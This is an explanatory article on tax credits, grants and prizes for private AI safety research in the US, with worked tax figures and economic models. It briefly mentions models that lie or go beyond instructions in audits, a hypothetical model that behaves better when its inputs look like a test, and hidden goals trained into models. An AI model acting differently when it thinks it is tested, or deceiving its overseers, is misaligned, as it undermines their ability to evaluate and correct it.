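# Tax credits and grants for private AI safety and alignment research

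## What the subsidies are and who has proposed them

Tax credits and grants for private AI safety research are public subsidies that lower what a company pays to make AI systems safer. A tax credit reduces the company's tax bill in proportion to what it spends on the research. A grant funds a particular project that a public body has chosen. Governments have long subsidised industrial research in both ways, on the grounds that much of the benefit goes to people other than the firm that pays for it. Since 2025, a few American authors and one member of Congress have proposed subsidies specifically for AI safety. As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted none of these proposals, and US tax law has no provision specific to AI safety research.

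Safety research is intended to make AI systems behave as they should, and to find, prevent or contain harm from them. Alignment research is the part that deals with a system's goals. Capability research is intended to make AI systems more powerful or useful.

Much safety research is ordinary software engineering with an unusual goal. In red-teaming, staff attack their own model, for example by trying to talk it into explaining how to make a nerve agent or leaking a customer's files, and colleagues then retrain it on the attacks that worked. In a behaviour audit, one model tests another in a long series of staged situations and flags those in which the second model lied or went beyond its instructions. In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Arbel (2026) considers both reasonable ideas for a future safety standard. Interpretability research is further removed from the product. Researchers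 examine the numbers inside a model as it works and try to establish which of them led to a given answer.

The costs are mainly salaries and computing time, and computing time can be harder to get. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a new "superalignment" team. According to Arbel, the team ended up with 1 to 2 percent.

### Deductions, credits and grants

Suppose a developer spends $1 million on such work and pays US corporate income tax at 21 percent. The simplest relief is a deduction, which lets the company subtract the $1 million from its taxable income. Its tax falls by $210,000, so the research costs it $790,000 after tax. Wages and rent are deductible in the same way, so an ordinary deduction doesn't favor research over other spending. A legislature can favor research by letting the company deduct more than it spent. The informal post *Tax incentives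 for AI safety* gives the example of an extra 50 percent deduction for safety researchers' salaries. If the whole $1 million went on salaries, the company would deduct $1.5 million and save $315,000 in tax.

A tax credit directly reduces the tax a company owes. A 25 percent credit on $1 million of research spending saves $250,000 for any company that owes at least that much, whatever its tax rate. Under the rules for the existing US research credit, however, a company must reduce its research deduction by the amount of the credit. If a new credit followed the same rule, the company would deduct only $750,000, which saves $157,500 at a 21 percent tax rate. The credit and deduction together would save it $407,500, so the research would cost it $592,500.

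Deductions and non-refundable credits have no immediate value to a company that owes no tax. A company that makes a loss must carry them forward to a profitable year, which may never come. If the credit is refundable, the government pays the company the $250,000 in cash right away.

A grant is money that a public body pays directly to a project it has picked, rather than through the tax return. It covers all or part of the project's cost and usually arrives before or during the work. If the public body contributes $250,000 to the same $1 million project and the grant counts as taxable income, a profitable company ends up $592,500 out of pocket, exactly as it would with the credit. A grant differs from a credit of the same size in who picks the research and when the money arrives.

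| Support for $1 million of research | Saving to a profitable company, ordinary deduction included | Cash this year to a company with no tax to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deduction | $210,000 | None |
| Deduction of 150 percent | $315,000 | None |
| 25 percent credit | $407,500 | None |
| 25 percent refundable credit | $407,500 | $250,000 |
| Grant of $250,000 | $407,500 | $250,000 |

### What US tax law already gives

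US companies can already claim both a deduction and a credit for research in general. The deduction is in section 174A of the tax code. From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for research costs over five years, which delayed part of the tax saving. Congress ended this requirement for domestic research in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law on July 4, 2025. According to PwC's *Section 174A restores optionality to tax treatment of US research activities* (2025), companies may again deduct domestic research costs immediately, including software development, for tax years that begin after December 31, 2024. They must still spread the deduction for research done abroad over 15 years.

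Congress created the section 41 credit in 1981 as a temporary measure, at 25 percent, and made it permanent in 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) describes the two versions that companies commonly use. The regular credit is 20 percent of research spending above a base, which depends on the company's past research spending relative to its sales. But the base cannot be less than half of the current year's spending, and since nearly all firms are subject to that minimum, the effective rate is usually 10 percent. The alternative simplified credit is 14 percent of research spending above half the company's average for the previous three years.

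If a developer spends $40 million on safety research every year and all of it qualifies, half its three-year average is $20 million. The simplified credit is 14 percent of spending above that amount, which comes to $2.8 million, or about $2.2 million after the developer gives up the matching part of its deduction. Extra spending earns less than 14 percent over time because it raises the base for the next three years. The Congressional Research Service puts the effective rate on additional research at 8.2 percent, averaged over both versions of the credit.

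The Section 41 credit is not refundable. Broadly, a company can use it and other business credits to cancel about three quarters of its income tax, and can carry any unused credit back one year or forward up to 20 years. Start-ups with gross receipts of $5 million or less can use up to $500,000 of the credit a year against payroll tax, but larger developers cannot.

Neither section mentions AI safety, but much safety research should qualify under the ordinary tests. The U.S. Code's *Credit for increasing research activities* requires a company to seek technological information that it can use in a new or improved product, process or piece of software. The company must do this by experiment, and the aim must be better function, performance, reliability or quality. The Treasury's regulation, eCFR's *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*, adds that the company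 must be uncertain at the outset whether or how it can get the result, or what design is right. It must then evaluate alternatives by modelling, simulation or systematic trial and error, though the research need not succeed.

In one of the Treasury's examples of qualifying work, a company designs and tests several algorithms for distributing traffic across its web servers because it does not know which will handle the load. A team that tests several ways of training a model to resist manipulation, without knowing which will work, seems to be in the same position.

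Some safety work would not qualify, because the statute excludes the social sciences, routine quality testing, research after commercial production has begun, research done abroad, and research to the extent that someone else's grant funds it. Interpretability work with no product in view could also have trouble qualifying, because the tests require a product.

The tax code treats safety research and capability research more or less alike. If a developer moves $1 million of qualifying spending from one to the other, it keeps the same deduction and the same credit. The existing subsidy lowers the cost of research in general but gives the developer no reason to prefer safety research. Congress could single out a field, as it has done before. Section 41 contains a separate 20 percent credit for payments to energy research consortia, and those payments don't have to exceed a base amount to qualify.

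### Proposals for a safety credit

The most specific proposal is *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page memo from March 2025 by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies on technology policy. The memo starts with the example of OpenAI's superalignment team, which the company disbanded less than a year after announcing it and whose two leaders both resigned. It proposes a 25 percent tax credit for investment in what it calls AI security research and responsible development.

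To claim the credit, a company would have to spend more on such research than it had the year before, publish its findings (with redactions where publication would create a security risk), and maintain a public Responsible Scaling Policy. Some developers use this name for a document that describes how they test their models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. The group wanted each policy to cover risk assessment, ethical commitments, security, bias, transparency, incident response and human oversight. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would administer the credit, and could consult the federal standards institute (NIST) and the Federal Trade Commission about definitions. The credit would expire after ten years. The group thought this was long enough for companies to plan around, and that the expiry would be a good occasion for a review.

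Eight areas of research would count:

- AI governance, meaning oversight frameworks and risk management
- protection against attacks and unauthorized access
- robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
- bias and fairness
- alignment
- transparency, including interpretability
- data privacy
- collaboration between people and AI

The new credit would cover a broad range of work, including research into how people can work better with AI, which is hard to tell apart from product development. It would also cover governance research, which is partly social science, a field that section 41 excludes.

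The group also published an explainer, *AI Security Tax Incentives*, with a confusing worked example. In it, Haykel imagines a developer called Matrix that earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel takes a quarter of that spending, $10 million, and treats it as income exempt from tax. At a 21 percent tax rate, the exemption would save Matrix $2.1 million, whereas a $10 million credit would save it the full $10 million. The group presumably meant the larger figure, since both documents use the word "credit" throughout.

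Haykel also applies the 25 percent to all $40 million. On this reading, a company that spends more than it did the previous year gets the credit on everything it spends. The memo's wording does not quite rule out another reading, in which only the increase earns the credit. If Matrix had spent $36 million the year before, it would get $10 million on the first reading and $1 million on the second. A bill would have to settle this, and also whether a company could claim both the new credit and the one in section 41 for the same spending, since the group says only that its credit should complement existing incentives. For developers running at a loss, Haykel suggests in a footnote that Congress could make the credit refundable, or let companies transfer or trade it.

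The group wanted its proposal included in the Republican budget bill of 2025. Axios thought an incentive would win support more easily than a rule, because Republicans had almost no interest in new AI regulation. The bill passed as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which gave AI developers an immediate deduction for all domestic research but no safety credit. In February 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed four credits in section 41: the regular credit, the simplified credit, one for basic research at universities and one for energy research. There is no sign that any member of Congress has introduced the group's terms as a separate bill.

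*Racing to Safety*, a 2026 article in the *SMU Law Review* by the tax scholar Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes a broader scheme of three measures. The first is a credit for safety research, modeled on the credit that Congress gave drug companies in 1983 for work on rare diseases.

Their second measure would give businesses and individuals a tax reduction for buying AI services that had passed a safety certification. Arbel gives the example of a business choosing between two model providers, only one of which comes with a 10 percent credit on each token, the unit of text by which providers bill. The credit would depend on the product, not on where its maker is based, so a foreign developer with American customers would also have a reason to seek certification.

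Third, the government would take back tax benefits from developers whose systems proved unsafe and spend the money on public safety work. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier draft from 2025, says it would also have imposed surcharges on companies for preventable safety risks, such as deploying a system that foreseeably harms critical infrastructure. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel mention only the recapture of benefits in the abstract of the published article. The draft also included faster deductions for safety spending, but these would no longer help with domestic research because companies can now deduct its whole cost in the first year.

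The customer credit and the penalties both require an agreed way to tell whether a finished system is safe, which a plain research credit does not. Arbel accepts that nobody yet has a full set of criteria, and would start with common-sense requirements and revise them once or twice a year. That might work, but the need for a safety test makes these two measures harder to legislate than the research credit, for which the IRS would only have to decide whether the research was really about safety, itself not a simple question. The scheme remains an academic proposal, and there is no sign of a bill based on it.

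### The grant bill, and what Congress has taken up instead

One proposal, for grants, reached Congress as a bill. Representative Kiley of California introduced H.R. 6402, the *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* bill, on December 3, 2025. It would have the National Academy of Sciences, a private body of scientists that advises the government, set up a grant programme for "safe AI models and safe AI research".

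Most of the bill is about planning. The Academy would consult industry, government and universities, take public comments, and write guiding principles. Within a year of enactment, it would send Congress a detailed proposal with an administrative budget and a request for funds. The proposal would identify the areas that need more research and explain how the Academy would invite applications, evaluate recipients and check whether they had achieved what they promised. The bill provides no money, so even if it passed, no grant could go out until Congress had voted the funds. It also does not define safe AI or specify who may apply, so it is unclear whether private companies would be eligible.

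The House referred the bill to its Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, and there is no sign that it has moved since. In June 2026 the committee advanced a different bill, from Representative Jay Obernolte, that would write the federal AI standards office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A broader draft, summarised in *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Obernolte's office, would authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for that office to develop voluntary standards and evaluate AI systems. The money would fund the government's own AI safety work.

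H.R. 7576, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would give businesses a tax credit for training their workers in AI. The credit would cover 30 percent of the cost, up to $2,500 per worker a year, according to ModernAction's *AI Workforce Training Act*. The bill is in committee.

The wider debate about tax and AI is now mainly about how to get money from the industry. In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) discuss taxes on automation, on tokens and on the electricity that data centres use, as well as a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. They do not discuss a credit for safety research, though they do not claim to list every option.

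The leading bills on advanced AI rely on compulsion. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three they take most seriously: the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They do not mention a subsidy for companies' own safety research in any of the three bills.

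## The economic case for paying companies to do safety research

Arguments for subsidising safety research usually rest on two claims. One is that a company's findings help its rivals, who pay nothing for them. The other is that much of the damage an AI system causes falls on people who neither built nor bought it. Either problem gives a company reason to spend too little on safety. A research subsidy addresses the first fairly well but the second only partly.

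### Findings that help rivals

A spillover is a benefit of research that goes to someone other than the firm that paid for it. Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that firms do too little basic research because much of its value ends up in other firms' products. Kenneth Arrow added in 1962 that knowledge is hard to sell because buyers cannot judge an idea until they hear it, and then they no longer need to pay for it.

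Research findings are close to what economists call a public good. A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for others, and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training an AI system on human judgments. People compare two of the system's attempts at a task, and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. The researchers wanted a safe way to give a system goals that are hard to write down. Anthropic and Meta later trained chatbots with versions of the method and paid nothing for the idea.

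If a developer keeps a safety method secret, other companies benefit little from it, so there is little spillover for a subsidy to reward. Secrecy also wastes most of the good the method could do, because the method is non-rival, meaning any number of companies could use it at once. This waste is the best reason for the publication rule in the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation.

Research can also harm rivals. When several firms race to the same invention, each spends partly to take customers from the others, and together they may spend too much. The Congressional Research Service concludes from the economic literature that the helpful spillovers outweigh this harm. Safety research probably takes fewer customers from rivals than capability research does, so the balance may be even better for safety research, but this is a guess.

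### Harm to outsiders

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market pressure is much weaker against accidents that hurt other people than against those that hurt a product's buyers. Customers can leave a developer whose chatbot gives them wrong answers, but someone who catches an engineered virus may not be a customer. Courts can make up some of the difference by awarding damages, but a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Trout, who works for an AI insurance business, adds that a disaster at one developer would damage the whole industry's reputation. Each developer therefore gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

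A research subsidy doesn't change a developer's incentive to use the safeguards that the research produces. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $5 million a year in computing power and lost sales, and would prevent $20 million a year of expected harm, of which $2 million would fall on the developer. Even if the government had paid for the research, the developer wouldn't install the safeguard, because running it would cost more than the developer would save.

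The subsidy helps if further research brings the safeguard's running cost below $2 million, because the developer will then adopt it out of self-interest. So a subsidy can reduce harm to outsiders by making safeguards cheap enough to adopt, and some safety research aims to do that. If a safeguard stays expensive, the government would have to require it or make the developer pay for the harm.

### How large a subsidy the argument supports

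In a simple benchmark, the share of a project's cost that the government should pay depends on the size of the spillovers. Suppose that each dollar a project earns for the company is worth *m* dollars to society as a whole, the company included. A project that costs *C* and earns the company *B* is worth doing if *mB* is more than *C*, but the company will do it only if *B* is more than its own share of the cost. If the company pays *C/m*, it will do the projects that are worth doing and no others, so the government should pay the rest, which is a share of 1 − 1/*m* of the cost.

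If research is worth twice as much in total as it earns its developer (*m* = 2), the subsidy should be 50 percent. For example, a $1 million project might earn its developer $600,000 and be worth $1.2 million in total. The developer would turn it down without help, but would go ahead if a subsidy cut its cost to $500,000.

The Congressional Research Service arrives at far lower figures. Most of the estimates it cites put the social return on research at two to four times the private return, and one goes up to 20 times. Yet it puts the best average credit at only 14 percent if the multiple is two and 21 percent if it is four. (One passage of its report gives 12 percent for the first case, but its formula produces 14.)

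| Social return as a multiple of private return | Simple benchmark | Congressional Research Service | Subsidy on $40 million a year, benchmark and CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 14.0% | $20 million and $5.6 million |
| 4 | 75% | 21.0% | $30 million and $8.4 million |
| 20 | 95% | 26.6% | $38 million and $10.6 million |

The gap arises because the methods multiply different quantities. The Congressional Research Service treats research as an asset that loses 17.45 percent of its value each year. Investors also want a return of about 6.78 percent, so a dollar's worth of research must bring in 24.23 cents a year to cover both the lost value and the return.

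The service applies the multiple only to the company's net return of 6.78 cents, while the benchmark applies it to the whole 24.23 cents the company needs to earn. Under the service's method, if society's net return is twice the company's, the company should keep investing until its own net return has fallen by half, to 3.39 cents. It then needs to earn 20.84 cents, which is 14 percent less, and a 14 percent credit makes up the difference. This method could not justify a credit above 28 percent, however large the multiple, because the 6.78 cents are only 28 percent of the total.

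The figures of 14 and 21 percent are better read as minimums, for two reasons. First, the multiple of two comes from a 2013 study by Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen, who estimated gross returns, before subtracting depreciation. The multiple should therefore apply to the whole 24.23 cents. Second, research loses value to a company partly because rivals catch up, but society loses nothing when they do, since a safety method is still useful after every developer has copied it.

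The 25 percent credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed would be right if *m* were only 1.33 on the simple benchmark, or about nine on the Congressional Research Service's method. Safety research that qualifies for the existing credit already gets an average of 8.2 percent, so a new credit would only need to supply the remainder of the justified rate.

All these multiples are for industrial research in general, and there seems to be no comparable estimate for AI safety. They also leave out most harm to outsiders, and counting it would raise the figure for research that prevents such harm. The Congressional Research Service warns that legislatures have little evidence to guide them in choosing which fields to favor.

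### What developers spend now

The best-known evidence of underinvestment is OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power to the superalignment team, which reportedly got 1 to 2 percent, though the two percentages may be of different totals. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) records that OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. That amount is fixed, so its share of the total shrinks as the company buys more chips. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled in a year, a fifth of the original stock would have been about 7 percent of the new one. Growth like that would explain part of the shortfall, but not all of it, since the team lasted less than a year and 1 to 2 percent is well below 7 percent.

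Anthropic published a more direct measurement in September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of the company's computing power for AI research and development. The estimate covers one week, July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). It relies on best-effort labels, and Anthropic normally plans its computing power as one pool without tracking each job. The company also cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so the share doesn't measure its whole safety effort, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

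Six percent can still be a lot of money. Gan, citing Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, reports that the company spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If three quarters of that went to research, 6 percent of the research spending would be about $250 million a quarter, or roughly $1 billion a year, not counting salaries. That is 25 times the spending of the $40 million developer.

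Larsen and Dean (2026) include a similar split in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, in an example of the accounts they want developers to publish. The example gives 64 percent of computing power to capability research, 4 percent to other research and 4 percent to classifiers that screen user requests. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how a developer could use as much computing power to run safeguards as to research them. A research credit would not normally cover running them.

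A small share does not by itself prove underinvestment. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, but they relied on expert judgment and did not calculate what the extra money would achieve. Gan attempts that calculation, starting with a developer that gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety, 50 percent to capability research and 45 percent to customers. He uses a forecasting group's scenario with a 75 percent chance that people lose control of AI. In his calculation, raising the safety share to 14.8 percent by taking computing power from customers cuts that chance to 58 percent, and doing more of the safety work early cuts it to 51 percent.

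This result depends mostly on Gan's assumptions, including how well safety research works. In his model, half of the learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of that power. Doubling the share of computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The extra research is still worthwhile in the model because the danger is so large. The answer would be different if the danger were small or the research rarely worked.

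### Work that pays for itself

Much safety work makes a product better. Few companies would hire an AI agent that deletes their files, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method from 2017, helped turn language models into chatbots that people pay for. Trout finds less need for outside pressure where accidents hurt the buyer, since customers already push developers to prevent them. Developers would do much of this work anyway, so a subsidy for it would mostly give them money without adding research.

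That is a good argument against paying for everything called safety, but there is still a case for a subsidy. A method can earn its inventor money and still be worth several times as much to others, as the 2017 method was. Customers also have little reason to pay for research that mainly protects strangers, such as work on stopping a model from helping to make a nerve agent. But the same team often does this research alongside work that customers will pay for, sometimes in the same experiment.

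### Riskier systems, sooner

Cheaper safety research may also encourage a developer to take more risks. Suppose research halves the chance that a given system causes a serious accident. If the developer then releases a system that would otherwise have been twice as dangerous, the public is no safer. Some evidence suggests that safety work does limit how quickly developers release systems. Anthropic told investors that it had delayed some models and limited early access to others so that its safety measures could keep up. Faster safety research would presumably have brought those releases forward.

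Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied a related question with a mathematical model of a race. Each company buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A company's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. The winner takes a prize unless there is a disaster, which costs every company something. Two equations describe what the computing power buys:

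- performance = *B* × (computing power for performance)^β
- safety = *A* × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that the company avoids causing a disaster. *A* and *B* are constants, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing power. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises.

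When the companies are identical, cheaper computing power makes the world safer only if θ is less than α/β. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, which makes the threshold 1, and a price cut leads a company to double the computing power it uses for both safety and performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 19 percent if θ is 0.5 but worsen by 16 percent if θ is 1.5, because in the second case the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. Nobody knows the value of θ. It could be negative in a market such as self-driving cars, where customers won't buy a fast system that isn't safe.

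Subsidising just one company can also backfire. In the model, a modest subsidy can lead its competitors to cut corners to keep up, even if the subsidised company is somewhat more careful than they are. A very large subsidy has the opposite effect because it puts the company so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. This is relevant to a non-refundable credit because only profitable developers could use it straight away.

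The price in the model is for computing power that a company can use as it likes, whereas a safety credit would lower the price of safety work alone. The credit should therefore shift companies towards safety. This effect would be partly offset because a company that is less likely to cause a disaster is more likely to collect the prize, and so has more reason to race for it. But if developers could claim the credit for capability research labelled as safety research, it would become a general price cut, and whether it helped would again depend on θ. In his summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen is unenthusiastic about plain price changes and prefers subsidies with conditions, such as a discount for companies that pass a safety audit.

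### Scarce people and computing power

A subsidy increases the amount of research only if there are people available to do it. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee compared federal research spending with the pay of American scientists and engineers. He found that much of the money went into higher pay, because the number of scientists rises slowly, and that the usual estimates of how much research the spending bought could be 30 to 50 percent too high. The Congressional Research Service raises the same possibility about the existing credit, since wages made up 70 percent of the costs companies claimed in 2014.

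Suppose a developer with a $40 million safety budget raises it by 10 percent, and 70 percent of the budget is salaries. If there are no more specialists to hire, $2.8 million of the extra $4 million goes to higher pay for the same people, and only $1.2 million buys anything new. The developer could hire researchers from other employers, but a university or government institute may then lose them.

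Safety research is probably less exposed to this than physics was. Developers already employ many capability researchers with similar skills, and better-funded safety teams could attract some of them. AI is also taking over part of the work. According to IT之家, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task while people supervised.

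As AI does more of the research, computing power becomes the tighter limit. Gan notes that Anthropic buys most of its computing power under multi-year contracts and that demand has exceeded its supply. In the short run, more safety research therefore means less capability research or less service for customers. In Gan's main scenario, moving a unit of computing power to safety reduces the danger by 25 percent more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customer service, because progress also slows. A tax credit would let the company choose which of the two to cut.

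The shortage of computing power could also make the credit less effective. Gan infers that Anthropic values computing power for research at more than customers would pay for it, because it withholds so much from them. A credit would lower the bill for computing power used on safety, but to use it that way, a developer in that position would have to give up capability research that it values at more than the full bill.

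## Choosing between a tax credit, a grant and a legal requirement

With a tax credit, the government pays part of the cost of safety research and the developer decides which research to do, whereas with a grant, a public body decides. A legal requirement makes the developer do the research and pay for it. A grant and a credit of the same size can leave a profitable developer paying the same amount, so the choice between them depends mostly on practical matters.

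| | Tax credit | Grant | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the work | The company | A public body | The legislature or a regulator |
| When the money arrives | After the company files its tax return | Usually before or during the work | There is no public money |
| Who can use it | Companies that owe tax, or any company if the credit is refundable | Anyone the programme admits, including universities | It binds every company the law covers |
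| What the administrator must know | Whether the work counts as safety research | Which proposals are most worth funding | What level of safety is adequate, and how to check it |
| Cost to the government | Open-ended unless Congress caps it | Limited to the programme's budget | Enforcement only |
| How to end it | An expiry date or a new tax law | Stop funding new projects | Repeal the law or change the rule |

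A tax credit's cost is open-ended and could be large. If all of Anthropic's roughly $1 billion a year of computing power for safety work qualified, a 25 percent credit would cost the government $250 million a year for one company. That is two and a half times what Representative Obernolte's draft bill would authorize for the federal AI standards office.

Most of the money from a tax credit would probably go to big companies. In *Tax Incentives for Research and Development*, Rao and Simcoe (2026) reviewed the evidence and concluded that credits increase research, though estimates of how much vary widely. Evidence increasingly suggests that small firms respond more strongly, but large multinationals receive most of the money. Young companies that run at a loss get a third less value from the federal research credit than the national average, according to research that Coughter summarises for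 the innovation-policy group SSTI. A refundable credit or a grant would help them.

Arbel considers flexibility an advantage of research subsidies, because Congress could increase them if AI advances quickly and cut them if it stalls. Grants are easier to adjust this way, since Congress can stop them by not funding them for the next year. To cut a tax credit, Congress must pass a tax law over the objections of the companies that claim it. The existing research credit was meant to be temporary but became permanent.

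### Who should choose the research

A developer knows things about its models that outsiders do not. Suppose its staff notice that an unreleased model behaves better when its inputs look like a test. With a credit, they could start investigating that week, and the company could claim back part of the cost later. To get a grant, they would have to explain the problem to a public body and wait for a decision, and the developer might replace the model in the meantime. Competitions at Innovate UK, Britain's main public funder of business research, typically span two calendar years, as Pless (2021) notes in *Are "Complementary Policies" Substitutes?*.

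The drawback of a credit is that it pays the same rate for every project, however useful the project is to others. Suppose two projects cost $1 million each. One makes a chatbot more reliable and would earn the developer $800,000. The other, early work on how training shapes a model's goals, would earn the developer only $100,000 but would be worth $5 million to society as a whole.

Leaving income tax aside, a 25 percent credit cuts the cost of either project to $750,000. The developer goes ahead with the chatbot project and still turns down the early research. The credit would have to exceed 90 percent for the developer to accept the early research, and the developer would collect that rate on the chatbot project too. A grant of slightly more than $900,000 could go to the early research alone. A grant could also go to a university, which may have the right people but owes no corporate income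 tax for a credit to reduce. However, it is hard for the public body to recognise which early ideas are worth $5 million.

A prize avoids some of that difficulty because the government pays only for a result. The AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026, a bipartisan bill, would have the National Science Foundation run competitions with prizes of at least $1 million. Possible topics include health, energy, cybersecurity and explainability, which overlaps with interpretability, according to *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*, a summary from Senator Cory Booker's office. The foundation would set each competition's target and the method for checking entries. It could accept donations from companies but could not consider them when picking winners.

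Prizes suit problems where success is hard to achieve but easy to check. For example, researchers could train a hidden goal into a model and reward the first team to find it. Nobody can yet write a similar test for whether a powerful model is safe in general. Entrants must also pay for their work in advance, and most win nothing. If five equally good teams compete for $1 million, each wins $200,000 on average. Even a guaranteed $1 million is only 2.5 percent of what a developer with a $40 million safety budget spends each year, so prizes of this size would mainly attract universities and small companies.

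### Using a grant and a credit together

A government could offer both a grant and a tax credit, as Britain does for industrial research. Pless studied whether a more generous credit makes grants more or less effective. She used two cut-offs in the British rules, where firms of nearly the same size received different amounts of support.

For small firms, Pless used an Innovate UK rule that sets a cut-off at 50 employees. For industrial research, the agency pays 70 percent of a project's cost if the firm is below the cut-off and 60 percent if it is above it. Firms with 49 and 51 employees are otherwise much alike, so a jump in research spending at the cut-off should reflect the larger grants. Britain also made its research tax credit for smaller companies 39 percent more generous on average from 2008–2012 to 2013–2017, and Pless measured how much the jump grew after that increase.

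Research spending grew by about £460,000 a year per firm, compared with average spending of £249,000 in the sample. Both figures exclude research funded by the grants. The estimate comes from 386 firms with 20 to 80 employees and is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about £80,000 to £840,000. Firms did not seem to be relabelling ordinary investment as research, since ordinary investment did not fall. Their revenue per worker rose by about 17 percent.

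For larger firms, Pless used the credit's 500-employee cut-off. Companies below it received a credit worth, on average, 17 percentage points more of their research costs than companies above it. Among firms with 250 to 750 employees, she compared how much research spending rose with direct government funding on each side of the cut-off. Each extra pound of funding was associated with a £3.23 increase in research spending below the cut-off, where the credit was more generous, and a £6.61 increase above it.

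Firms that win public money differ from those that don't, which biases both figures as estimates of a grant's effect. Pless argues that this bias should be about the same on both sides of the cut-off, so the difference between the figures reflects the credit. On that assumption, the more generous credit cut the effect of direct funding by about half.

In her *Discussion of Jacquelyn Pless "Are 'Complementary Policies' Substitutes?"*, Stantcheva (2019) offers the explanation that small firms use grants and tax credits together to cover fixed costs, while large firms collect them for projects they would have done anyway. A start-up might buy equipment with a grant and use the credit to help hire people to use it, whereas a large company could already afford both.

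The later version, Pless (2025), *Are Complementary Policies Substitutes?*, reaches the same conclusions with a somewhat different sample, but its yearly estimates for small firms suggest a smaller effect. On average, the jump at the cut-off was about £266,000 higher after the credit increase than before. Pless is also more cautious in the abstract, describing financial constraints as a likely explanation.

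The leading AI developers are far bigger than any firm in this study, where the larger firms spent about £1.4 million a year on research. If the pattern extends to them, giving a large developer both a grant and a tax credit would be wasteful. Arbel similarly argues that the big developers have plenty of money and that a safety credit is meant to change how they divide it.

A grant can also reduce a tax credit, because firms in Britain and the United States usually cannot claim a credit for research that a grant has funded. Suppose the developer spending $40 million on safety research qualifies for a 25 percent credit on all of it, which comes to $10 million. If it then receives a $10 million grant toward the same work, its credit falls to $7.5 million. The grant costs the public body $10 million but adds only $7.5 million to the developer's total support.

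Small firms respond more strongly to subsidies, but how much to pay them also depends on how much their research benefits others. In Research Money's *OECD analysis finds new evidence for balancing direct and indirect support*, Lester, a critic of Canada's research subsidies, argues that these spillovers are much smaller for small firms than for large ones. His preliminary estimate of the best subsidy was 15 to 20 percent for small firms and 25 to 30 percent for large ones. Canada's credit for small firms was 35 percent, and adding a grant could raise the total to 60 percent. The difference between small and large firms might be even greater in AI, since much safety research requires access to the strongest models, which large developers control.

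### Audits, fines and subsidies in one model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) compares subsidies with regulation mathematically. In its setup, one AI provider sells access to its language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the reputational damage or pays the penalty, and the provider loses nothing directly.

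The companies make their decisions in this order, each anticipating what will follow:

1. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety training for its model.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the access fee.
3. Each agency chooses how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The agencies choose how much to sell, and those quantities determine prices.

More training prevents more accidents, but with diminishing returns. An agency's cost for each unit it sells, before the access fee, is

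cost = *a* + *b* ÷ (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *k* is the agency's own safety training and *n* is the provider's. The provider's training is less relevant to any one agency, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well it carries over. The cost of accidents that training can reduce is *b*, and β measures how quickly it reduces them. *a* includes everything else.

Each agency adds training until the total, *k* + *n*^ρ, reaches a target:

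target = (β*bA* ÷ λ)^(1/(1+β))

*A* is the effect of an agency's costs on its profit, and λ is the price of its safety training. If the provider has already reached the target, the agencies add nothing.

Left alone, the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because each hopes to win sales from the others. The provider may spend too little, because its training helps every agency but it recovers only part of the value through access fees.

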